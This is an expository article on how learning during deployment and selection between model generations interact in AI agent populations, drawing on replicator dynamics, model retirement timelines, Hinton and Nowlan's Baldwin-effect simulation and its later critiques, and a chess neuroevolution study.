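# How learning during deployment and selection between generations interact in AI populations

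## Learning, selection and the speeds at which they run

An AI agent is a program that uses a trained model to carry out tasks for someone. Populations of agents change in two ways. Each agent adapts while it is in use, and the mix of agents shifts as developers release new models, customers switch between them and old ones go out of service. Biologists have studied the same two processes, which they call learning and evolution, since the 1890s. Their models of evolving populations usually either leave out learning or assume that it finishes long before the population changes much.

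Suppose a company uses an agent to process its invoices. In the first week, staff point out that one supplier writes dates in the American order and another always forgets the tax number. The agent saves these corrections to a file, reads the file before each new batch and makes fewer mistakes. This is *within-deployment learning*, in which an agent changes through its own experience. Fourteen months later, the developer withdraws the underlying model, and the company moves the job to a newer one. The withdrawal is an example of *selection*, in which a population changes because some types leave more copies or last longer than others. No individual agent has to learn anything for this to happen.

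Selection in this sense does not have to improve anything. *Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) points out that a type's success often depends on which other types are present, so the types that selection favours change as the population changes. A population playing something like rock-paper-scissors can cycle forever without getting better at the game.

The other terms also come from biology, and they fit AI unevenly. A *generation* is the replacement of one released version or checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts) by its successor. A *lineage* is a chain of versions, each derived from the one before. A shared product name is weak evidence of a lineage, since a developer can give a familiar name to a model it trained from scratch. The *deployment lifetime* is how long one version or one agent stays in use, measured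 in time or number of tasks. A version may last a year while each of the many agents running on it lasts for one conversation.

The *genotype* is what a successor inherits, and the *phenotype* is the behaviour or form that results once learning and circumstances have acted on it. For an AI agent, the obvious genotype is the weights, plus whatever instructions and tool code every copy starts with. The phenotype is what the agent does in use, such as how it handles invoices in its third month. The analogy is loosest in how learning affects inheritance. In most animals, the cells that make eggs and sperm are separate from the cells that do the learning, so a skill acquired in life doesn't change the genes. A neural network has no such barrier, because further training changes the same weights that the developer later copies.

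### What an agent learns in use, and what outlives it

The quickest channel of learning is the *context*, the text that the model processes as it works, including its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of its last actions. A correction can change the model's answer a minute later without changing its weights. The effect lasts only while the text stays in the context, and it ends with the session. A successor doesn't inherit the effect unless somebody copies the text into its context.

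The invoice file is an example of *stored memory*. Software around the model saves notes and puts them back into the context in later sessions, so the learning lasts as long as the file does. Because the file is outside the model, the company can attach it to the successor on the day of the switch. The successor inherits the full text but may not behave the same way, since a note that one model followed as a firm rule may have less effect on another.

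*Weight updates* are the deepest form of learning, in which the developer or a customer trains the model further on records of its use. What the model learns this way needs no reminder in the context and lasts until someone retrains or withdraws the model. The cycle of use and training takes about five hours for one commercial coding model. A successor inherits the learning if its own training starts from the updated weights. If the developer starts afresh, only the records remain, and the new model has to learn from them again.

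Customers' own updates are harder to preserve. When OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, shuts down a model on its retirement list, it also shuts down every version that customers have fine-tuned from it, meaning trained further on a narrower set of examples. A customer could in principle repeat the training on the replacement, but from 6 January 2027 OpenAI's self-serve platform will accept no new fine-tuning jobs, even from active customers.

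It is unclear how much agents use these channels. *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026), the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported first results from EBR-bench, a test in which models repeatedly play the complex board game Earthborne Rangers. There was little evidence that the models learned from experience. This is only one game, and a model that gains nothing from replaying it may still benefit from a note about date formats. But where an agent learns next to nothing, a modeller should hold learning at its starting value rather than assume it has finished.

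Biologists distinguish two ways that learning can affect later generations. In the *Baldwin effect*, which Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan simulated in 1987, learning changes which genotypes selection favours, although offspring inherit nothing that their parents learned. A company would produce this effect if it deleted the invoice file at every switch and chose as the next model the one that picked up corrections fastest in trials. In *Lamarckian inheritance*, offspring inherit what their parents learned, as happens when a company passes the invoice file to the next model.

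### A slow equation and a fast one

Suppose that a population holds two types, A and B, with A making up a share x and B the remaining 1 − x. Write a and b for their payoffs, meaning whatever leads people to keep or copy a type: tasks completed, money earned, customers retained. The average payoff is xa + (1 − x)b. If a type's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average, then

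dx/dt = x[a − xa − (1 − x)b] = x(1 − x)(a − b).

This is the *replicator equation*, which Lechon-Alonso and colleagues call the most widely used model in evolutionary game theory. The factor x(1 − x) makes change fastest when the two types are equally common and stops it once either type has vanished. The equation has no term that creates new types.

Oddly, a single agent that learns in small steps obeys the same equation. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, sets out the result, which Börgers and Sarin proved in 1997 for a simple kind of reinforcement learning (learning from reward). The agent picks each action with some probability p. When an action pays u, on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent raises that action's probability by αu(1 − p), where α is the step size, and lowers the others to match. With two actions that pay a and b, the expected change in the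 probability of the first is

p · αa(1 − p) − (1 − p) · αb · p = αp(1 − p)(a − b),

which is the replicator equation with a probability in place of a population share. The theorem has limits. It holds as α shrinks to zero, and over a fixed, finite stretch of time. Garrido-Merchán shows how much a finite step can matter with a related rule, multiplicative weights, playing rock-paper-scissors against itself at a step size of 0.1. Over 2,000 steps the distance from the equal mixture of the three moves grows from 0.036 to 1.20. In continuous time that distance would stay constant.

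So the equation alone does not settle whether a model describes learning or selection. To have both, one needs a second variable. Let y stand for something learned, such as A's skill at the work, and let it change by a rule g of its own. Let ε be the speed of selection relative to learning:

dx/dt = ε x(1 − x)[a(x, y) − b(x, y)]

dy/dt = g(x, y)

If ε is small, x hardly moves in the time that y takes to settle. One can therefore hold x still, solve g(x, y) = 0 for the settled value y = h(x), and put that value into the equation for x:

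dx/dt = ε x(1 − x)[a(x, h(x)) − b(x, h(x))]

This step, called *timescale separation*, reduces the two equations to one, in which learning appears only through the value that y settles to. It requires that such a value exists for each x and that y approaches it.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, take the same step for agents with two learning parts. A critic estimates how valuable each action is, and an actor shifts the agent's choices towards the valuable ones. They set the critic's learning rate far above the actor's and replace the critic's estimates with their settled values. The actor then follows a replicator equation with an added term for exploration. They separate the two because, when actor and critic adapt together, the value estimates can be inaccurate and bias the changes in behaviour.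 Both processes run inside one agent, so the paper supports the method but doesn't provide evidence about generations of models.

When ε is not small, the single equation goes wrong by an amount that one can write down. Take the simplest fast rule, dy/dt = h(x) − y. Learning then trails its settled value, and to first order

y ≈ h(x) − ε h′(x) x(1 − x)[a − b],

so the error grows in proportion to ε. The resting points, where neither x nor y moves, are the same for every ε. Whether the population reaches them is a different question, as a constructed case makes plain. Let y be how well everyone else has learned to cope with type A, let it follow dy/dt = x − y, and let A's advantage be a − b = 4(x − ½) − 6(y − ½). Type A gains from being common and loses more than it gained once the others have adapted. The shortcut sets y = x, which leaves an advantage of −2(x − ½), and A's share glides to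 one half. The full pair of equations does the same while ε is below about 0.27. Between 0.27 and 1 the share overshoots one half and spirals in. Above 1 it spirals outwards and one half is no longer stable. A single equation in x cannot oscillate at all, so a modeller who starts from the shortcut will never see this happen.

Even without feedback, timing can change which type wins. In a second constructed example with the invoice agent, type A learns, improving steadily from 40% success to 80% over its first 200 tasks and then staying there. Type B does not learn and succeeds on 70% of tasks throughout. The settled-value shortcut predicts that A will spread, because 80% is higher than 70%.

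| Replacement after | Share of lifetime spent learning | A's average success | B's average success | A's share after ten generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 tasks | 0.4% | 79.9% | 70% | 79% |
| 300 tasks | 67% | 66.7% | 70% | 38% |

The last column assumes that the two types start in equal numbers and that each generation copies them in proportion to their average success. Both rows compare the same two types, which break even at a lifetime of 400 tasks. If each A passes its file to its successor, every A after the first generation starts at 80%, and A then has the advantage even when replacement comes after 300 tasks.

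### How long a model stays in use

Actual model lifetimes run to months or years. The dates below come from endoflife.date, a website that tracks when software goes out of support. For the Claude models and GPT-5, the developers' own notices give the same end dates.

| Model | Released | Withdrawn | Time in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 43 months |
| Claude Opus 3 | 4 March 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 months |
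| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 (scheduled) | 16 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 18 December 2025 | 23 July 2026 | 7 months |

Recent general-purpose models have lasted a little over a year, and specialised ones less. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, as it stood on 3 December 2026, the company gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released Claude model and will not retire its newest models until at least a year after release. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but may retire a preview model with two weeks' notice.

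Developers set these dates, and a customer may face earlier ones. In *Scheduled for Retirement*, T-Systems, which resells access to other firms' models, set the last day for Claude Opus 5 as 30 November 2026, about four months after the model's release. Anthropic will keep the model running until July 2027 at the earliest.

Generations also overlap. By the release dates on endoflife.date, Anthropic released five successors to Claude Opus 4.5 between November 2025 and September 2026, one every 60 days on average. All six models were still answering requests at the start of December. Cost limits how many can coexist, since Anthropic says the cost of keeping old models available grows roughly linearly with the number it serves. A retired model could also return, because Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again.

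Models stay available much longer than they stay the best. Epoch AI combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4, released in March 2023, led the index for about a year. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times between early 2024, when Claude 3 Opus displaced GPT-4, and mid-2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

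Which of these periods counts as the lifetime depends on the customer. A customer who always moves to the leading model replaces its agent about every seven weeks, while one who waits for the retirement notice keeps its agent for a year or more. The difference hardly matters for the invoice agent, which does 100 tasks a day. It finishes its 200 tasks of learning in two days and does 4,900 tasks in seven weeks. An agent that closes the company's books once a month would do about fourteen tasks in the whole service life of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so if it also needed 200 tasks to learn, it would be replaced before it finished learning.

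## Hinton and Nowlan's model of learning guiding evolution

Learning can influence which model a company chooses next even if the company deletes what the old model learned at every switch. The American psychologist James Mark Baldwin made this argument about animals in *A New Factor in Evolution* (1896), when biologists still disputed whether parents pass on what they have learned. An animal born with only part of a useful instinct can learn the rest and so survive to breed. Its young inherit the partial instinct but not the lesson. Because each generation learns the rest afresh, the species lasts long enough for inborn variations to complete the instinct. Baldwin's example was grasping with the thumb opposite the fingers. If all the young that failed to learn the grip died, the species could rely on learning until an inborn version appeared. Henry Fairfield Osborn and Conwy Lloyd Morgan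 published similar proposals in the same year, and George Gaylord Simpson named the idea the Baldwin effect in 1953.

Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, knew of no simulation that had measured how large the effect of learning on evolution could be, so they wrote one. They deliberately chose an extreme case, in which an organism gains an advantage only if its small neural network has exactly the right wiring. A network with one wrong connection gives no more advantage than a network with twenty.

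### How the simulation works

The population has 1,000 individuals. Each has 20 genes, one for each possible connection in its network, and each gene has the value 1, 0 or ?. A 1 means the connection is present, and a 0 means it is absent. A ? is a switch that the individual can set either way during its life. Later authors assume that the right network has all 20 connections, so that 1 is always correct and 0 always wrong. This makes the model easier to follow without loss of generality.

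In the first generation each gene is ? with probability one half, 1 with probability one quarter and 0 with probability one quarter. The average individual therefore starts with ten undecided genes, five correct ones and five wrong ones.

An individual then has up to 1,000 guesses, and at each one it sets all its switches at random. If the whole network comes out right, it stops guessing and keeps those settings. This is about the crudest learning possible, since a failed guess has no effect on the next one. The individual only needs to recognise the right network when it has it. Hinton and Nowlan noted that this ability has to exist before learning can guide anything.

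Fitness depends on how soon the individual succeeds. If it uses i guesses, its fitness is

F = 1 + 19(1000 − i)/1000.

An individual born with the right network scores 20. One that finds it on the 500th guess scores 10.5, and one that never finds it scores 1.

To make the next generation, the program carries out 1,000 matings, picking parents with probability proportional to their fitness. Each mating produces one child, which takes the first parent's genes up to a random point and the second parent's genes after it. There is no mutation. The child receives the genes its parents were born with, so a parent that guessed ten switches correctly still passes on question marks.

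In this model, copying the learned settings into the genes would be easy because each gene controls one switch. Hinton and Nowlan pointed out that copying becomes very hard when each gene influences many connections, because it requires working backwards through development and learning to find the genetic change that produces a given skill. A developer who copies trained weights avoids this problem.

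### From a spike to a slope

Without question marks, 20 genes with two possible values each make 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 genotypes. Only one is correct, so a random genotype has about a one in a million chance of being right. Biologists often picture fitness as height on a map where similar genotypes lie close together, called a *fitness landscape*. Here the landscape is flat except for one spike. An individual with 19 correct genes is no fitter than one with none, so selection does not favor it.

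Question marks, the undecided genes, help only individuals with no wrong gene, because a single 0 makes every guess fail. The chance that a starting individual has no 0 is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.0032, so the first generation contains roughly three such individuals. They have about 13 undecided genes on average, and an individual with 13 has about an 11% chance of success in its lifetime. *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks* (Harvey, 1993) puts the resulting chance that at least one individual in the first generation finds the right network at 43%.

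The expected fitness follows from the rule for F. Suppose an individual has q undecided genes and all its other genes are correct. Each guess succeeds with probability p = 1/2^q, and the average number of guesses it uses, counting a complete failure as 1,000, is [1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰]/p. Each guess costs 0.019 of fitness, so

F(q) = 20 − 0.019 × [1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰]/p.

An individual with five undecided genes has 32 possible combinations and needs 32 guesses on average to find the right one, which lowers its expected fitness by 0.61 to 19.39. With ten undecided genes there are 1,024 combinations, slightly more than the number of guesses in a lifetime. The individual never finds the right combination in 38% of lifetimes and uses 639 guesses on average, so its expected fitness falls to 7.87.

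| Undecided genes (the rest correct) | Chance that one guess succeeds | Chance of success in a lifetime | Expected fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no guess needed | certain | 20.00 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | almost certain | 19.39 |
| 8 | 1 in 256 | 98% | 15.23 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 62% | 7.87 |
| 13 | 1 in 8,192 | 11% | 2.11 |
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 3% | 1.29 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.1% | 1.01 |

The fitness values match Harvey's. Without learning, the fitness in every row below the first would be 1. Learning puts a slope around the spike, and on most of it an individual with one more correct gene leaves noticeably more offspring. Hinton and Nowlan compared this kind of search to looking for a needle in a haystack while someone tells you when you are getting close.

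The slope exists because learning takes up part of a life. If a modeller replaced learning with its end result, every individual without a wrong gene would score 20, since unlimited guesses would always find the right network. Selection would then remove the 0s but would not favour a 1 over a ?, so the slope would become a plateau. Long lifetimes come close to this. With 100,000 guesses, an individual with ten undecided genes would average 19.8, almost as much as one born perfect. If lifetimes were short, with only 32 guesses, an individual with five undecided genes would average 7.9, and the slope would shrink to the few genotypes nearest the spike. So the model needs learning to be slow enough to take up a noticeable part of a life, but fast enough to finish fairly often.

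### What happened to the three kinds of gene

In the 1987 run, the 0s disappeared within about 20 generations. By generation 50, the share of 1s had risen to about 55% and the share of question marks had settled near 45%. In *How to Shift Bias* (1996), Turney calculated the fitness these shares imply. An average individual has eleven correct genes and nine undecided ones, which gives a fitness of about 11.6. He estimated that fitness without learning would be about 1, because 50 generations of 1,000 individuals make only 50,000 tries at a problem with a million possible answers.

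The 11.6 is the expected fitness of one individual with exactly nine undecided genes, and the average over a mixed population could differ. The 45% is also doubtful. Harvey rewrote the simulation, ran it 20 times for 500 generations and found between 6% and 20% of genes still undecided. A re-implementation by Richard Belew had settled at about 30%. Harvey could not explain the 45% and suspected a quirk of the original program or a hand-drawn graph meant only as a rough guide. By his figures, an average individual ends with between one and four undecided genes and a fitness above 19.6, which would make learning look even better.

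Hinton and Nowlan attributed the survival of some question marks to weak selection, since an individual with only a few finds the right setting almost at once. The fitness values support this, as going from eight question marks to seven raises expected fitness by 15%, while going from one to none raises it by 0.2%. But Harvey showed that weak selection cannot be the whole explanation. In a population of 1,000, chance outweighs selection only when an advantage is well below 0.05%, and even removing the last question mark gives a larger advantage than that.

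In Harvey's explanation, an individual with a fitness nearly 20 times that of everyone else typically appears between the fifth and the fifteenth generation. Within about ten more generations, half or more of all the genes in the population come from that individual. Its question marks spread along with its correct genes, an effect known as *hitch-hiking*. By then the remaining differences in fitness are small, and *genetic drift* takes over, meaning that a gene's share rises and falls at random because some individuals leave more offspring by luck. If the 1s at some position die out, they cannot come back without mutation. In 19 of the 20 runs, at least one position ended up with a question mark in every individual. Turney attributes the persistence of question marks to recurring mutation, but Harvey's mechanism does not require mutation.

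Learning also speeds up evolutionary search without mating in *Model of Interaction between Learning and Evolution* (Red'ko, 2014), where individuals only copy their genes with occasional mutations. The speed-up ends when learning becomes so effective that selection no longer favors one genotype over another.

### Populations that find the answer without learning

Hinton and Nowlan reported that evolution without learning never solved the problem. They argued that it would fail even if a correct genotype arose by chance, because mating would break the genotype up. A correct individual that mated with an ordinary one would leave, on average, fewer than one correct child. The biologist John Maynard Smith repeated this argument in a commentary in *Nature*, and it became the accepted view.

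Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, worked out the number of correct children and got a different answer. If one parent has all 20 correct genes and each of the other parent's genes has an even chance of being correct, the child is correct only if every gene it takes from the second parent is correct. The chance is one half if it takes one gene, one quarter if it takes two, and so on. Averaged over the 19 possible cutting points, this gives about 1 in 19. With a fitness of 20, the correct individual mates so often that, in a population of 1,000, it leaves about two correct children. The number doubles again in the next generation, and the genotype spreads quickly. Santos and colleagues found that it also spreads when a child's genes can switch between its parents several times, as long as the chance of a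 switch between neighbouring genes is below about 16%.

Their simulations support this. With 1,000 individuals, no learning, and 1s and 0s equally common at the start, the correct genotype took over the whole population in 17% of runs, after 174 generations on average. With 10,170 individuals, about 1% of the number of possible genotypes, takeover was almost guaranteed. With 100,000, it took 28 generations on average, about as fast as the learners adapted in the 1987 run.

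Santos and colleagues analysed copying without mating, which is closer to how developers reproduce a model. They calculated that the correct genotype would dominate an infinite population within 15 generations, even if only a quarter of genes were correct at first. An earlier analysis by Fontanari and Ronny Meir had estimated about 520 million generations, because it treated the genes as if they were reshuffled one by one in every generation. The 15-generation figure measures only how fast the correct genotype spreads, because an infinite population contains it from the start, whereas a real one has to evolve it.

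The correction about mating applies only when correct genes are already common, in which case a correct genotype can spread without learning. When they are rare, mating destroys the genotype faster than it can multiply, as originally stated. In the first generation of the 1987 run, for example, only a quarter of the partner's genes are correct, and the same calculation gives about 0.7 correct children.

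Another criticism is that the 1987 numbers happened to fit together well. With ten undecided genes on average, each individual has 1,024 combinations to try and 1,000 guesses. If the genotype had 30 genes and the guesses stayed at 1,000, even an arbitrarily large population of learners would need more than 1,000 generations.

Learning also takes many guesses. A thousand learners with a thousand guesses each can test a million networks per generation. Santos and colleagues calculated that a population of 100,000 does as well without learning, so one extra individual is worth about ten guesses. Hinton and Nowlan had claimed that a guess could be almost as useful as a new organism. Even at a tenth of that value, guessing is the more efficient way to search wherever ten guesses take fewer resources than making one more individual, which is usually the case for animals and trained models.

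### How often the learned wiring becomes inborn

Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, had a more basic objection to the 1987 result. A graph in which 0s vanish and question marks persist shows that selection favours the ability to learn, which they found unsurprising. Baldwin's idea requires the learned wiring to become inborn, so the question marks must vanish too. The many later studies of the model had mostly plotted the same graph, and none had counted how often the correct genotype took over.

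Whether the 1987 run shows the Baldwin effect depends partly on how the term is defined. The run does show it if the term means only that learning changes which genotypes selection favours. The run did not reach the further step of *genetic assimilation*, in which a trait that individuals once had to learn becomes built in.

Fontanari and Santos therefore reran the original model between 100,000 and 100 million times for each setting. They followed each run until the population had lost all its 1s at one of the 20 positions or every individual had the correct genotype. The last row of the table comes from Santos and colleagues.

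| Population of 1,000 | Genes at the start | Runs in which the correct genotype took over | Average generations to takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning, up to 1,000 guesses | 25% correct, 25% wrong, 50% undecided | 16.7% | 2,026 |
| No learning | 25% correct | about 1 in 10 million | not reported |
| No learning | 50% correct | 17.2% | 174 |

With the same starting share of correct genes, learning made takeover more than a million times as likely. The chance without learning is an extrapolation, since an event that rare is hard to observe. Fontanari and Santos fitted a curve to runs that started with more than 34% of genes correct and extended it down to 25%. The exact factor is therefore uncertain, but a moderate error in the curve could not account for so large a difference.

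The effect of learning on the odds of takeover depends on the starting mix of genes. If 10% are correct, 10% are wrong and the rest are undecided, learning improves the odds by about 24 orders of magnitude. If almost half are correct and few are undecided, learning makes takeover less likely.

The chance of takeover also depended on the number of guesses per life. It was highest at about 256, well below the 1,000 that Hinton and Nowlan allowed. With more guesses, individuals with a few question marks did nearly as well as individuals with none, so selection to replace the last question marks was weaker. This weakens the suspicion that Hinton and Nowlan tuned their numbers to produce the effect, since a limit nearer 256 would have made takeover more likely.

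Fontanari and Santos then made the number of guesses allowed inheritable, starting each individual with a value between 1 and 2,000. Selection favoured high values because fitness falls with the fraction of the allowance used. An individual that needs 100 guesses scores 16.2 with an allowance of 500 and 19.1 with an allowance of 2,000. However, high values also make the wiring less likely to take over the population's gene pool.

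A large enough population can therefore solve the problem without learning, and so can a population of 1,000 in about a sixth of runs if half its genes are correct at the start. But learning lets selection reward a partly correct genotype, which can make a practically impossible search feasible when correct genes are scarce and undecided ones are common. Even then, five runs in six ended without the correct genotype taking over.

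How much this effect matters outside the simulation depends on whether real fitness landscapes look like a spike on a plain. Hinton and Nowlan said the effect is of little interest to anyone who believes that evolution usually has gentle slopes to climb without the help of learning. Santos and colleagues add that, more than a century after Baldwin's proposal, nobody had produced convincing evidence of the whole process in nature.

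### Cooperation and shared information

If the key is a slope around the spike, something other than learning might create it. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) removes the question marks, so each of an agent's 20 genes is 1 or 0, and has the 1,024 agents work in groups of four. A group succeeds if, for each of the 20 properties, at least one member has the correct gene. Successful groups stay together, and the others reshuffle, up to 20 times per generation. The earlier an agent's group succeeds, the more likely the agent is to become a parent. Agents whose groups succeed immediately are 20 times as likely to be chosen as agents whose groups never succeed.

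At the start, 30% of genes are correct, so an agent has six correct genes on average and practically no chance of having all 20. About one group in 256 still succeeds because its members make up for correct genes the others lack, and that is enough for selection to act on. The average number of correct genes then rises quickly to 16 and more slowly towards 20. Without cooperation, the population makes no progress.

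The slowdown at 16 has the same cause as the persistent question marks. When agents have 16 correct genes on average, a random group succeeds 97% of the time, so an agent gains little from a 17th correct one. Houghton removed the slowdown by favouring as parents any group members who had all 20 correct genes themselves. He calls the model simple to the point of caricature and offers it as a demonstration. The model applies only to abilities that individuals can pool, so it suits thinking and behaviour better than a trait like an eye.

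A group of AI agents that divides up a task could produce the same pattern. If customers judge the group as a whole, a model that lacks some abilities can stay in use as long as its partners have them. Houghton did not study AI agents, but nothing his model relies on is specific to animals.

*An exploration of asocial and social learning* (O'Neill and Brabazon, 2021) compared learners and non-learners more fairly. In the original setup, a learner tests up to 1,000 networks in its life and a non-learner tests one, so learners might do better only because they try more networks. The study therefore gave each non-learner 1,000 random variants to try as well. This helped more of the non-learners' runs find the answer, but the learners found it consistently and in much earlier generations. The learners' advantage thus comes partly from their genes. A learner keeps its correct genes fixed and guesses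 only the rest, and selection then favours learners with less to guess.

They also made the problem harder by letting the number of traits vary, so an individual has to find both the right number of traits, 20, and the right value for each. They estimated the chance of doing this at random as about one in a trillion. They ran each method 100 times, with 1,000 individuals, 50 generations and 1,000 guesses per life.

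| Method | Runs that found the answer, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No learning, with 1,000 random variants each | 0 |
| Guessing values only | 0 |
| Guessing values and length | 9 |
| The same, with a memory of failed guesses | 11 |
| The same as guessing values and length, plus information about the length of the best individual so far | 69 |

O'Neill and Brabazon call the last method social learning, since individuals use what others have found. The gain probably has more to do with their search program than with social learning in general. On its own, the program tended to produce solutions that were far too short, averaging between three and five traits, and the shared information raised the average to about nine. A different fix for short solutions might have helped as much.

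The shared length is also not a Baldwin effect in the strict sense, because no gene records it. From the second generation on, individuals use a length that an earlier generation found. Baldwin's 1896 term for this was "social heredity", meaning the skills that young animals pick up from those around them. He counted it as a form of heredity because it passes abilities from one generation to the next and influences which inborn variations survive.

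## Chess-playing networks: learning that slows or redirects inherited change

Learning helped Hinton and Nowlan's population find its one correct wiring, but chess rewards many styles of play. In *Personality Requires Struggle*, Resendez Prado (2026) bred neural networks that could learn during each game, alongside networks that could not. After 50 generations, the learners were no better on average than the non-learners, and separate populations of learners seemed to have grown further apart in how they played.

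Each individual in the population is a *controller*, a set of eight small networks. A larger model, trained on 400,000 human games, proposes moves and gives each a probability. It is a weak guide, since its first choice matches the move a human played only 21.3% of the time. The controller reshapes these probabilities, then feeds the position after each of the three leading moves into a network called Perception and plays the move with the highest total output. Two controllers with different Perception networks can therefore pick different moves from the same proposals.

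A controller inherits its wiring and weights. In each generation, 20 controllers play 20 games each against Maia2, a program that imitates human players of a chosen rating, here a modest 1100. The better half survive, and crossover and mutation refill the population. During a game, every weight also changes after each move by

Δw = 0.01 × a × (r − b),

where a is the activity of the unit feeding the connection, r is the reward for the move and b is a running average of earlier rewards. A weight can drift at most 0.3 from its inherited value, and each update pulls it slightly back. Offspring receive the weights as they stood before learning, so the inheritance is not Lamarckian.

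Fitness is 60% agreement, 20% calibration (agreeing when the move predictor is confident and exploring when it is not) and 20% win rate, with a draw counted as half a win. The paper defines agreement as playing the predictor's first choice, but its 22.5% baseline for the predictor with no controller is how often the predictor matches Maia2. It is therefore unclear whether selection rewarded agreement with the predictor or with Maia2.

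### Exploration, lottery and transparency

The main comparison has ten runs with learning and ten without, each from a different random start.

| After 50 generations | With learning | Without learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average fitness | 0.471 | 0.485 |
| Average win rate | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Average agreement | 40.4% | 41.8% |
| Agreement, lowest to highest run | 31.7% to 54.1% | 33.9% to 48.0% |
| Fitness gained per generation, last ten | 0.0014 | 0.00018 |

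The differences in average fitness and agreement could easily be due to chance. Resendez Prado calls the learners' regime *exploration* because their fitness was still rising when the runs ended at generation 50. If both groups had kept improving at their existing rates, the learners would have caught up around generation 62.

He calls evolution without learning a *lottery*. The non-learners' fitness rose early through a few lucky mutations and then stalled, since the program always keeps the best controller unchanged. One run never improved on the controller it found in generation 3. Eight of the ten non-learning runs, but only one of the ten learning runs, ended with a win rate of exactly 0.50, the score for drawing every game. Elsewhere the paper gives seven instead of eight, which fits its p-value of 0.020, but the difference is large either way.

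The paper's central claim is that the learning runs at first resembled one another more than the non-learning runs did, but differed more from generation 34. By the end, the variance of their agreement was 2.36 times as large. The evidence for this is thin. One test gives p = 0.041, but the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.78 to 6.35, which includes 1, or no difference. The trend over generations has a far smaller p-value, but it is hard to trust because each generation descends from the one before. Resendez Prado acknowledges that the ratio could be a false positive. A repeat with equal fitness weights and four runs per condition gave a ratio of 1.68, in the same direction.

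He also took two controllers from the learning populations and had each play 100 games at each of three opponent ratings, with learning on and with it off. Against Maia2 at 1100, learning improved the "diplomat", which had the highest agreement, from 25% to 41%, but lowered the "fighter", which had the highest win rate, from 34% to 25%. The fighter also fell from 25% to 4% against Maia2 at 1400. It had scored 65% during evolution, so selection on 20 games had probably rewarded some luck.

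Even without learning, the diplomat agreed on 44% of moves, which the paper interprets as partial genetic assimilation. But the populations that never learned averaged 41.8%, so ordinary selection could explain the result.

In the third regime, *transparency*, the same engine served as both move predictor and opponent. When that engine was Maia2 at 1400, the controllers stopped altering the predictor's moves by generation 13, and at 1600 by generation 7. Against a different engine, Stockfish at about 1600, agreement stayed near 31%. Resendez Prado suggests that systems trained by playing against themselves may lose variety in the same way. But learning was on in all these runs, so they show the effect of the opponent and not of learning. The fitness formula also gives agreement the most weight, which favours controllers that leave the predictor's moves unchanged.

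The study is a preprint that covers one game and uses one move predictor, which supplies rich information about each position. An earlier design, which used Maia2 as the predictor and had no look-ahead, ran for 150 generations and produced almost no spread between runs. Removing the look-ahead from the new design also narrowed the spread. The wider spread may therefore depend on this architecture as much as on learning.

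### When learning speeds up selection

Resendez Prado compares his result with a theory by Paenke, Sendhoff and Kawecki, which he takes to predict less variety among learners. The theory's main result, in *Influence of plasticity and learning on evolution under directional selection* (2007), gives the conditions under which plasticity speeds up or slows down a population's response to selection that keeps pushing a trait in one direction.

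Let x be the inherited value of the trait, f(x) its fitness without learning and F(x) its fitness with learning. The *gain* from learning is the ratio g(x) = F(x)/f(x). For a low type and a high type,

F(high)/F(low) = [f(high)/f(low)] × [g(high)/g(low)].

When individuals reproduce in proportion to fitness, only the ratios between their fitness values matter, so learning widens the high type's advantage if the high type gains proportionally more and narrows it if the low type does. *The Influence of Learning on Evolution* (Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff, 2009) proves this for any finite population in which, across the range of types present, fitness rises steadily and the proportional gain from learning either only rises or only falls. The paper measures the speed of evolution by how far the average x moves in one generation.

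Suppose that learning adds 1 to everyone's x. If fitness equals x, a type with x = 4 is twice as fit as a type with x = 2. Learning raises their values to 5 and 3, a gain of 25% for the high type and 50% for the low type. The high type is then only 1.67 times as fit, so learning slows selection although both types are fitter. If fitness is exp(x²), learning speeds selection. A type with x = 2 is e³, or about 20, times as fit as a type with x = 1. After learning, their values are 3 and 2, and the ratio rises to e⁵, or about 148. If the two types start in equal numbers, learning raises the high type's share of the next generation from 95.3% to 99.3%.

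According to the 2009 paper, learning that adds the same amount to everyone's trait value x speeds up evolution where the logarithm of fitness curves upwards and slows it where the logarithm curves downwards. Learning can therefore slow evolution even where fitness itself curves upwards. If fitness is x² and learning adds 1 to x, the fitness ratio between individuals with x = 4 and x = 2 falls from 4 to 2.78. If fitness is exp(x), the logarithm is a straight line and learning doesn't affect the speed.

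The gain can also change direction as a population evolves. In one simulation, Paenke and colleagues let individuals with higher x learn more, on a fitness curve that rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. Learning sped up evolution at first, but once the learners' average x passed 0.14, the gain began to fall and learning started to slow evolution. In the 1987 simulation, the gain rises nearly all the way up the slope.

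Paenke and colleagues also applied the condition to living animals, using an experiment by Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki. Fruit flies chose whether to lay their eggs on pineapple or orange, and the experimenters bred only from eggs laid on one of the fruits. For some populations they first added a bitter chemical to the other fruit, so the flies could learn to avoid it. The table gives the flies' inborn preference for the fruit favoured by selection.

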